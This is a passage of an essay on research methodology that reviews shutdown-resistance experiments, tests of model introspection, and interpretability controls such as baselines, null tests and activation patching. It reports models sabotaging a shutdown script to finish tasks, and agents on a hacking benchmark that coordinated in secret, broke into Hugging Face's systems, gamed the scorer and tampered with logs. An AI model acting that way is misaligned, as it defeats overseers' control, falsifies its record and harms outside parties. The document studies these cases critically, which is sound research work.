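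### Testing whether the instructions were ambiguous

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar environment and varied the instructions. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if its very next action was to request the next problem, so a run where it looked around first and then obeyed counted as a failure. Each row below comes from 1,000 runs.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
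|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else, and it should do so by requesting the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model, and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

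They also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and both models always complied. With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.6%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original behaviour came from unclear instructions. Gemini had two orders from the same user and no indication of which took priority. Its written reasoning supports this. The reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% of the much rarer failures in the second. This evidence is weaker than the compliance rates, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, and because Gemini classified the reasoning, with people checking a sample.

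The clearer instructions are also a less decisive test than the jump to 100% suggests. A model with a mild preference for survival and a stronger tendency to obey would comply too. The new wording also changed two things at once by specifying which order took priority and telling the model how to carry it out.

The version in which the shutdown comes last is a better test of whether a model is trying to stay alive or only to finish its work. Once the work is done, only the first motive gives it a reason to resist. All three models complied, which counts against a strong survival motive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that a weak one could still exist. They argue only that the behaviour depends too heavily on wording for this environment to measure such a motive.

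The threat to wipe the model was less informative than it could have been, because it was added to instructions that the model already obeyed in every run. Adding it to the milder warning, under which 16% of runs still failed, would have left more room for a survival motive to affect the results.

Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. A survival motive predicts this rise, while ambiguity about which instruction takes priority doesn't obviously do so. But Palisade thought the claim was so unrealistic that the models probably recognised the situation as fictional, in which case they could have been acting out the familiar story of a machine fighting for its life.

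One reader of Palisade's results ran a further test, rewriting the prompt as a marking scheme that gave the model points for the maths until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. Adding a similar warning to this prompt made no appreciable difference. This favours the idea that the models were trying to maximise whatever looked like the score, although the reader had tuned the wording on two of the models.

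### What Palisade's later runs left unexplained

Palisade also tried clearer wording, with less success. In its early tests, OpenAI's codex-mini still sabotaged the script in 47% of runs after being told to allow the shutdown even if it hadn't finished its task.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises a later Palisade study of thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown had very different effects on them:

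| Wording | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interrupts the task | | | 67% |
| This takes priority over literally any other instruction | | | 2% |

If a model resists only because its orders are unclear, a clear order should end the resistance. It may keep resisting if training has taught it to put finishing the task above almost everything else. GPT-5 and o3 look like the first case. Grok 4 looks more like the second, except in the last row, where the strongest wording nearly always ended the resistance.

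The figures for Grok 4 also conflict. Live Science reports that stricter wording *raised* its resistance from 93% to 97%. The position of the instruction could account for this. In its early experiments, Palisade found that models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to do the opposite and give developers priority. Neither ambiguity nor a survival motive explains that result, and Palisade had no explanation either.

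Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, and these worked less well than the prompts they had written themselves. So the two groups' results don't contradict each other much, because their prompts were worded differently and the models were sensitive to the wording.

How hard researchers searched for a prompt also matters, because with enough attempts they can probably find wording that produces or removes almost any behaviour. A Palisade researcher made this point and added that the group had found shutdown resistance on about its second try. If so, the effect didn't come from a long search, but readers of a paper usually can't tell how long the search was.

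### Whether a drive to finish the task is reassuring

By this stage, Palisade and its critics broadly agreed that the models were trying to finish their work, but they still disagreed about how reassuring that was.

Many AI safety researchers have long expected AI systems to resist shutdown because of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system can't solve maths problems, or do much else, once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. One commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results argued that the experiment showed this kind of reasoning. On that view, a model that concludes anew in each conversation that it should stay on is about as dangerous as one with a permanent wish to survive.

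Nanda replied that the difference matters a great deal. If resistance comes from a goal in the prompt, prompt writers can add a limit, such as an instruction that shutdown always comes first. A wish to survive that came from training would persist under any prompt. He claimed only that this experiment was no longer evidence of such a wish, not that models lack one.

Clear orders worked in most of these tests, so Nanda's reading fits the data better. But the commenter is worried about future models and unforeseen situations, where no one will have written the right order in advance. A test can't address that worry if researchers have already noticed the problem and fixed the wording.

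Thorstad objects to inferring a catastrophe from these experiments. He points out that no model in the study had to cause significant harm to keep running. Many goals, including any concern for human welfare, would give a system reasons to accept a shutdown that prevented a disaster. He also notes that the stubborn cases came mostly from one of the thirteen models and that all the results come from a single task.

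### Whether models can report on their own activations

Claims about self-knowledge raise a similar problem. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling a model's report introspection:

- *Privileged access*: the report has to depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- *Second-order computation*: the model has to represent something *about* its own internal states, such as "I was guessing when I gave that answer", as well as using those states.

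The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its activations, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as labeling a film review as negative.

They began with an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which worked like this:

1. Run a model on short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her.
2. Train a linear probe on the activations to recognise unethical behaviour.
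3. Use the probe's output to sort the sentences into two groups, and give each group a label.
4. In a fresh run, show the model some sentences with their labels and ask it to label new ones.

The models did well. Because the labels came from the models' own activations, Ji-An and colleagues took this as a sign that the models could monitor those activations. The boring explanation is that the models noticed from the examples that one label went with bad behaviour.

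To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that the labels no longer had anything to do with ethics. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, and a model that could inspect its activations might in principle have predicted the new labels perfectly. Accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

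Ji-An and colleagues also labelled sentences by their position along the directions in which the model's activations varied most, rather than by ethical judgement. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the average of each sentence's word vectors alone, before the network had done any processing. Given the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions.

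Singh and colleagues found the same thing in a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). In that study, researchers give false evidence that the capital of France is Rome to a model that has learned it is Paris. They measure how strongly the model's activations favour each answer, sort the strengths into three levels, and ask the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the word vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the question or the false evidence.

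| What it had to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier was detecting something as simple as how common a name is. The comparison may slightly favour the classifier, which had 450 training examples, while the models were given only 30 in the prompt. Even so, it shows that much of the information was available without looking inside the model.

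These controls show that the models *could* have succeeded without introspection, but not that they did so. The shuffled labels are also a demanding test, because a model might have access only to its meaningful states, just as a person may know that she is angry without being able to report the activity of an arbitrary set of her neurons. That would be a reason to design a better experiment, but the original one still can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict its results.

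### Injected thoughts and unusual prompts

Jack Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic (2025) avoid the problem of clues in the input. He added a vector for some concept to the activations of Claude models. He told the models in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on only some trials, then asked what they detected. The models reported a fair number of the injections and rarely reported one that hadn't happened. The text was the same on both kinds of trial, so the models must have been responding to something internal.

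But an injection also pushes the activations into an unusual state. Lindsey's design had only two kinds of trial, and in each kind, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are either both true or both false. A model that detects only strangeness would therefore get the same score as one that detects tampering. More trials of the same kinds couldn't tell these two models apart, just as more sets of numbers going up in twos couldn't help Wason's students.

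Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They left the activations unchanged and put a strange instruction in the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

| Trial | Did someone alter the activations? | Is something unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Strange prompt | No | Yes |

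They used open models because nobody outside Anthropic has the access needed to test Lindsey's Claude models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced his pattern when the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection". Llama did better than the Claude model he had tested, so anyone who counts this as introspection has to conclude that Llama is better at it. Both models also reported injections on many of the trials where the prompt was strange but nothing had been injected.

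Singh and colleagues then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, which addresses the objection that the models had no better answer available. Llama performed close to chance and still leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern, failed this version too.

The failure is rather extreme, because the strange instruction was in the prompt. A model that can't report such an instruction may not have understood the question. That weakens the experiment as evidence that these models lack introspection. It also makes their success on the easier version less impressive, since there is less reason to think they understood that one.

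Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect. They accept that a real internal monitor might detect a change without identifying its source. They also don't think that passing their three-way test would be enough to show introspection. A short program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large would detect many injections without representing anything about its own states.

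### Evidence for something more specific

If a model could reliably name the injected concept, its success would be harder to explain by general strangeness, which carries no information about whether the concept was bread or volcanoes. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) take a middle position, accepting that models detect an anomaly but arguing that they can't identify the injected concept. That leaves room for a real internal signal, though a much cruder one than "introspective awareness" suggests.

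Even if a model correctly named the injected concept, the experiment would need a control. Adding a vector for bread tends to make a model talk about bread whatever the question is, so the injection might produce the right answer without the model detecting it. Researchers could test for this by asking an unrelated question under the same injection and counting how often the concept came up.

Other experiments offer better evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that, after extra training, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model with the same information did. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights accurately. The models couldn't have guessed random weights from general knowledge. But Binder's model might have simulated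 its response and reported the result, and Plunkett's models might have stored facts about themselves in training. Neither process requires a model to monitor its own processing as it happens.

The remaining disagreement is about how the models produce their reports, and behaviour alone may not settle it. Singh and colleagues recommend looking for a mechanism inside the network that is separate from the one doing the task, and they cite work by Macar and colleagues (2026) as a first step. This is more practical for language models than for people or chimpanzees, since researchers can record every activation. A mechanism that responded to injections but not to strange prompts would be good evidence against the general-anomaly explanation. The evidence would be stronger if disabling that mechanism removed the reports without harming anything else the model does.

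### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Another weakness of laboratory tests of motives is that the situations are artificial. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of scheming experiments and recommends tracking real incidents as well. A large incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to find out why, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

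The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents may have been after the answers to the test, which is a more ordinary explanation than rebellion or escape. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

The order of events fits that conclusion. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days coordinating to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Since they already had a general cheat, they had little use for the answers, but they needed to know what the scorer would reject. An attempt to escape wouldn't explain why they worked so hard on their scores.

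The evidence is limited because the investigators had little time and relied on records that OpenAI gave them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the records weren't always reliable. "Trying to understand the scorer" also describes the purpose of the agents' work but, like the shutdown experiments, leaves open whether training had given them some more general goal.

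The explanation that the agents wanted a higher score is boring compared with a machine rebellion. Researchers have known for years that training can produce systems that exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. But the agents still attacked a real company that had no part in the test, and they coordinated in a way their developers had tried to prevent. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

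The agents' motive matters for choosing a remedy. If they attack other people's computers to find out how a scorer works, a scorer that is harder to fool, or training that doesn't reward cheating, might remove much of their reason to do so. Neither would do much about agents that were trying to escape. Whatever the motive, developers also need barriers that keep agents out of other companies' systems, and those barriers failed in July.

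## What baselines, null tests and ablations can settle

Many of the disputes so far depended on a check that somebody ran late. Researchers would catch many boring explanations sooner if they routinely ran baselines, null tests and ablations. But each check tests only something narrow, and a false explanation can pass all of them.

### When a simple method gets the same score

Suppose a network scores 80% on a grammar test, and the exciting claim is that it has learned grammar. If a program that only counts words also scores 80%, the network's score is weak evidence for that claim, because a system can reach 80% without grammar. The claim could still be true, since a network that had learned grammar might also score 80%.

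By Bayes' rule, if a claim had a 30% chance of being true beforehand, and the score was equally likely whether or not the claim was true, the chance is still 30% afterwards. It would have fallen only if the claim had implied a better score. For example, if simple probes do as well as sparse autoencoders, the claim "Sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests better than simple probes" is false, but "This network has a feature for harmfulness" could still be true.

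Two models can also get the same score but miss different questions. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the word counter misses 20. A network that only counted words should miss nearly all of the same 20. If the network being tested gets 16 of them right and misses 16 others, it also scores 80%, but word counting can't be its whole method. The questions the baseline gets wrong are therefore the most useful to look at.

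Beating a baseline rules out only that baseline. A better simple method, or the same one tuned more carefully, might close the gap, as happened with several of the neural-network recommenders.

### Choosing a null test

A null test needs a case where the claimed effect can't exist. Researchers can create one in several ways, and each addresses a different boring explanation:

| What the researcher makes random | Boring explanation it tests | Boring explanation it leaves open |
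|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | The result comes from the text or the analysis, without any training | The network learned something duller than the claim |
| The labels | The analysis can fit any labels at all | Something dull goes along with the real labels, such as the word "not" |
| The direction of a change to the activations, keeping its size | Any change of that size would do the same | The direction stands for a related but duller property |

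If the effect also shows up in the null test, the original finding is weak evidence for the claim, for the same reason as with a matched baseline. If the effect disappears, the researcher has ruled out one boring explanation and has to consider the others separately.

A baseline with random weights is especially important when the analysis is flexible. In one common method, researchers propose an algorithm that a network might be using and match parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap those activations between inputs and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that when the matching could be non-linear, even networks with random weights often scored above 0.8 out of 1. Simpler matching was more informative. In a network trained to use a particular algorithm for a logic task,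 it gave the right algorithm an almost perfect score and a rival about 0.75.

Comparing against random directions can change how a steering experiment is interpreted. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes pushing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along a direction associated with harmful requests. The model switched between complying and refusing in 23% of cases, which suggested that it used this direction to decide. A later test on 100 requests added 20 random directions of the same length. Most replies had been close to the borderline between complying and refusing, so almost any large disturbance could flip them. The most disruptive random directions flipped 61% of these borderline replies at one strength and 83% at a greater one, while the harm direction flipped no replies.

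### Theories that pass by being empty

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example of a bad theory that passes a sensible test. Physicists often try to describe a complicated system with a few variables, and they usually require that the variables' future values be predictable from their current ones. A "theory" that replaces every state of the system with zero meets this requirement perfectly, because zero always follows zero. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems, and only numerical errors stopped it from passing on the other five.

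The researchers then added a second requirement, that the variables preserve certain measurable quantities chosen in advance. The empty theory failed this requirement on all 129 systems. On artificial systems they built with known answers, the first requirement alone accepted 47 of 72 empty or wrong descriptions. The two requirements together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct descriptions.

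Those 24 correct descriptions matter as much as the 72 bad ones, because a test that rejected everything would also reject every empty theory. On the 129 chaotic systems, the two requirements rejected even the serious candidates. The researchers had only linear descriptions to test, which suit chaotic systems badly, so this failure probably comes from the candidates rather than the test.

The same paper found a similar gap in comparisons between language models. Researchers sometimes propose a map that translates one network's activations into another's, and support it with a score called CKA, which measures how similarly the two networks arrange the same inputs. But CKA doesn't depend on the map. Randomly rotating a good map left CKA unchanged at 0.61, even though the rotated map predicted the second network's activations worse than guessing their average.

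Their usual test accepted a map if either the map's CKA score or its predictions were good enough, and it accepted 12 of 20 null maps. A better test was to change the first network's activations, translate the change with the map, add it to the second network and compare the effects on the two outputs. This test rejected all 20 null maps and accepted the real map for all four pairs of networks.

Rejecting every null is weak evidence that a test works if the nulls are nothing like the real features. Researchers gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature a meaning by finding the token that followed it unusually often. A feature passed if its token was more than four times as likely as usual to follow it. All 16 null features failed, but they were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2, while the real features they were built from scored at least 137.

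The researchers then removed features that had passed and checked whether the model got worse specifically at predicting the associated token. It did for 45% of the 405 features they could test, compared with 0.5% of other features that were active about as often and as strongly. So the token was a useful clue to what a feature did, but more than half of the tested features that had passed the first test failed the second.

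They revised this experiment after seeing the results of an earlier version, which makes the exact figures less trustworthy. The earlier version gave 46% and 7%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the changes. They also left out features whose token was too rare to test, and counting those as failures would reduce the 45% to 31%.

### Checking that a test can find what is there

The features that failed may have had no specific effect on their token, or they may have had one that the test missed. A positive control can help tell these apart. The researchers removed directions that should have strongly affected the chosen token, and in the smaller of their two language models the test detected the effect for 90% of them. In that model, the test had supported 40% of the SAE features. If it missed one in ten real effects among those features too, the true figure would be about 44%, but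 ordinary features have weaker effects, and the test may well miss more of them.

In the larger model, the positive control failed. At one layer, removing the control directions usually harmed other predictions more than the intended one, and the test detected only 7% of these directions. The test supported 42% of ordinary features at the same layer, so the control directions were probably badly chosen.

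The result also depended on the intervention. For 65% of features, adding the feature where it was normally inactive helped the model predict the associated token, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A feature that fails one causal test may therefore still have the claimed effect.

Reblitz-Richardson describes a more striking failure in a test of whether the direction a model uses for refusing requests overlaps with three directions associated with moral content. The test measured the share of the refusal direction's length that lay within the space spanned by those three. A low share would normally suggest that refusal and morality are separate in the model.

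The positive controls, directions already known to be moral, scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at the last token before the answer in one OLMo model. But random directions, drawn to match the spread of the real activations, scored up to about 0.56. Because random directions can score higher than moral ones, this test can't show that moral content is absent.

The cause was that activations at that token varied in only a few ways. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many with the *participation ratio*:

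(sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

The variances here are measured along the main directions in which the activations vary. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. At the token before the answer, the ratio was 14.7. A random direction in a space of *d* dimensions typically has an overlap score of about √(3/*d*) with any three directions, which is 0.03 if *d* is 3,000 but 0.45 if *d* is 14.7. Unrelated directions therefore overlap a lot at that token simply because the activations vary along so few dimensions.

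However, the test can still be usable when the participation ratio is low, so the ratio alone isn't enough reason to reject it. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio was also low, but the moral directions scored 0.53 and the random ones 0.48.

A null can also fail because it scores so high that no real finding could beat it. In one Qwen model, a single number accounted for 59% of the variation in the activations. Random directions drawn to match that variation nearly all pointed the same way, so they scored up to 0.92 against the moral directions and up to 0.995 against one another.

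Reblitz-Richardson tried two repairs. One rescaled every number to have the same spread, and the other removed the few numbers that varied most. After the first, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10, so refusal seemed to overlap with morality. After the second, the refusal direction scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55, so refusal seemed not to overlap with morality. Anyone who had tried only one repair could have reported a clear result, but the result would have depended on which repair they chose. Reblitz-Richardson instead recommends measuring at a different position or with a different prompt format.

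Reblitz-Richardson saw each of these failures in only one or two models, all in one research programme. A list of caught mistakes also can't show how many the same checks missed.

### When removing a part misleads

If disabling part of a network stops it from doing something, the behaviour depends on that part in some way. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may have taken over its role.

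In a well-studied example, researchers give GPT-2 Small an unfinished sentence about Mary and John going shopping, which breaks off just as John is handing some milk to somebody. The model correctly continues with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a few *attention heads*, the units that move information between words. Some heads copy the right name into the answer, and others act as backups. In the same year McGrath and colleagues found that when researchers remove one part of a large model, later parts that are normally inactive on the task can switch on.

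Suppose the main head adds 3 points to the network's score for "Mary". The backup normally adds nothing, but adds 2.5 if the main head is missing. Removing the main head then lowers the score by only 0.5 points, and removing the backup alone changes nothing. A researcher could find the backup by removing both heads, or by measuring what each head contributes before and after the main head is removed.

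The opposite mistake is to treat general damage as specific. Suppose an ablation adds noise that lowers a network's accuracy on each step of any task from 99% to 95%. Its accuracy falls by only four points on one-step questions, but from 82% to 36% on questions that need 20 correct steps in a row. The ablated part looks as though it specialises in long reasoning, even though removing it harmed every step equally.

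To check for this, researchers can remove other parts of similar size and activity. If those removals also hurt long questions most, the pattern comes from the questions. The SAE experiment used such a comparison, and its 0.5% rate for matched features is the main reason to believe the 45% wasn't caused by general damage.

Interventions can also fail because they are too weak or because the behaviour has no room to change. In one experiment, Reblitz-Richardson added text excusing harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, and the model still refused in all seven attempts. This looked like a firm early decision to refuse, although text that worked 35% of the time would still fail seven times in a row about one time in 20. With stronger excuses, the model complied with six of ten requests, and with five of ten in a repeat.

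### Overwriting part of the activations

Setting activations to zero can put a network in a state it never normally reaches, so researchers often use *activation patching* instead, overwriting a part's activations with their values from another input. For example, they run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one part's activations taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model outputs "Paris", that part probably carries information about the landmark.

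Researchers also overwrite activations along a single direction, which they often find by having a program search for one with a large effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three internal numbers:

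internal numbers = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third number makes the output depend on the input. The first changes with the input but can't affect the output, and the second is always 0, though other values would affect the output.

An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the values for 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The first numbers differ by 4, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two positions, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch makes the network behave as if it had read its input from that direction, which it never does without the patch.

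Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They looked in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results. In the table, 0% means the patch didn't affect the model's preference between the names, and 100% means it made the two names equally likely.

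| What they overwrote | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the main heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

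Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching a single direction within the layer made it much less confident. Repeating the search with random weights in the layer produced an even more effective direction, so the search didn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

The direction in the residual stream was much more convincing. Its effect barely changed when the researchers removed the part of it that the name-copying heads can't read, and its cosine similarity to the direction those heads are most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching a direction can therefore be good evidence, but researchers also need to show that the network normally puts the information there and that later parts of the network read it.

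Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that these directions are a real part of how networks work and shouldn't be called illusions. They also criticised the test in the third row of the table, which removes whatever can't affect the output and checks whether the rest still works. They calculated that in the three-number network, the third number keeps only 20% of its effect under this test, although everyone agrees that it alone determines the output.

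Their calculation shortens the remaining direction. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the real one does. If both are restored to full length, as Makelov and colleagues did in their own experiments, both keep 100%. So the test can't identify the real direction in this small network, with or without restoring the length, which supports the criticism. The case against the direction in GPT-2 is stronger, because patching the whole layer didn't move the model towards the wrong name at all.

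Wu and colleagues also thought the search had failed, because the direction it found flips only 4.2% of answers. They thought the 46.7% shift exaggerates the direction's importance. A drop in confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% is also a shift of about half, without any change in the model's behaviour. But GPT-2 usually favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% shift would reduce that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that several such shifts together could change the answer.

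The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a search can easily find a direction that produces the desired answer for that pair but is useless for any other fact.

Later work has mostly kept the warning and tried to specify when it applies. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term *hidden pathway* for anything in a network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects behaviour during an intervention. It treats some unusual activations as harmless and focuses on those that activate such a pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch can activate a hidden pathway without making the activations unusually large, so checking their size won't reliably catch the problem. It also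 compares two results from the GPT-2 experiment: one direction in the residual stream shifted the answer by 140.7%, but the whole stream, which includes that direction, shifted it by only 123.6%. Even a direction that the network really uses can seem more important than it is if a program chose it for its effect.

### Two explanations with causal evidence

Interventions can also support two different explanations of the same network. This happened in a dispute over small networks that learned to combine shuffles, which is an example of what mathematicians call a group operation. Given two ways of rearranging five cards, a network had to name the single rearrangement that has the same result as doing one after the other.

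Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to third place. Both teams supported their accounts by intervening on the networks. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), both papers passed peer review and seemed credible until a third paper showed that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

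The matrix and coset accounts overlap. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a five-by-five matrix whose entry in the first column and third row is 1 if the first card moves to third place and 0 otherwise. A neuron that tracks this entry also detects a coset, the set of shuffles that move the first card to third place. Disabling the neuron would damage the network under either account, so the damage can't show which is right.

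Examining single neurons would be more informative. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 move the first card to third place. These 24 form a coset, and a neuron that detects it should respond equally to all of them. The matrix account allows equal responses but doesn't predict them, because a neuron could also mix several entries of the matrix. Unequal responses would count against the coset account for that neuron, and equal responses across many neurons would support it.

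Each side would also have to explain how the neurons together produce the right answer, in enough detail to predict the output of the same networks. The third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025), came close. They used their combined account to prove that many trained networks reach at least a certain accuracy, and couldn't get useful guarantees from the earlier accounts alone.

To expose such conflicts sooner, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time. Users would debate and revise guidelines for good experiments, which auditors could then apply. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of these proved wrong, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert people who follow it.

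Guidelines alone would probably not have settled the dispute about shuffles. One example guideline is that researchers should back up correlations with interventions, which both teams had done. Lan and colleagues accept that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and they want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements.

The case for continuing to review papers after publication is stronger. Reblitz-Richardson reported in an earlier paper that the late layers of a model were 7 to 15 times as fragile as the early ones. A rereading of the results after publication showed that most of the difference came from the larger activations in late layers, and correcting for their size reduced the ratio to about 2. A platform like the one Lan and colleagues describe could warn anyone who had relied on the original figure, but many researchers would have to spend time checking other people's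 work, and the platform is so far only a proposal.

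## How to get simple hypotheses considered

A baseline or a null test helps only if a researcher has thought of the boring explanation and takes it seriously enough to spend an afternoon testing it. Psychologists have tried several ways of getting people to do this, and some worked in the laboratory. There is much less evidence that they work for researchers who have a result they like.

### Considering the opposite

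*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the obvious remedy, telling people to be objective, with a more specific instruction. In one experiment, students with strong views on the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this situation usually find more faults in the study they disagree with. The researchers told some students to be as fair as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had come out on the other side. The other experiment was about how people choose questions to find out whether someone has a particular personality.

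In both of Lord and colleagues' experiments, which had 150 participants in total, considering the opposite corrected the bias better than the instruction to be fair. Hirt and Markman (1995) write in *Multiple Explanation* that the fairness instruction had no effect. One likely reason is that people who are judging unfairly already think they are being fair, so the instruction doesn't change how they judge.

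Researchers could easily borrow the more specific instruction by asking, before they accept a welcome result, whether they would have stopped checking if the same experiment had gone against them. That would help with the habit of looking for faults only in unwelcome results, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a boring explanation. The opposite of "Hans can think" is "Hans can't think", and von Osten could have considered that for weeks without suspecting that his own head movements were cueing the horse.

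It is less clear whether stronger motivation would help. Hirt and Markman cite a review which found that rewarding people for accuracy didn't improve their judgement, but they also cite an experiment in which the bias disappeared when people expected to justify their judgements to others and have them compared with experts' judgements.

### Explaining a different result

Hirt and Markman wanted to know which alternatives people need to consider. In their first study, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including how each had answered a test of risk-taking. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the data showed no link between risk-taking and success. Most of the students then wrote an explanation for a link the researchers had chosen, and some of them also explained a different one. Finally, all the students estimated the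 correlation.

| What the students explained | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers make better firefighters | 0.65 |
| Why risk-takers make worse firefighters | −0.17 |
| Why it makes no difference | 0.29 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 0.26 to 0.33 |

The students' estimates shifted a lot after they wrote one explanation, even though they hadn't chosen it. The estimates moved back when they wrote a second, regardless of which two explanations they wrote.

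But it brought them back only to about 0.3, and the correlation in the data was zero. The exercise removed the effect of the first explanation but not the students' prior belief, presumably that firefighters need to take risks. A researcher in a field that already expects a certain result could do the same exercise and still hold the field's assumption.

In their third study, Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball fans how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their division. Fans who had explained nothing said 46% on average, and fans who had explained why the Expos might win said 69%. Fans who explained an Expos win and then a win by the St. Louis Cardinals, a plausible rival, said 45%. Those whose second explanation was for a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well, said 64%, which wasn't significantly different from 69%.

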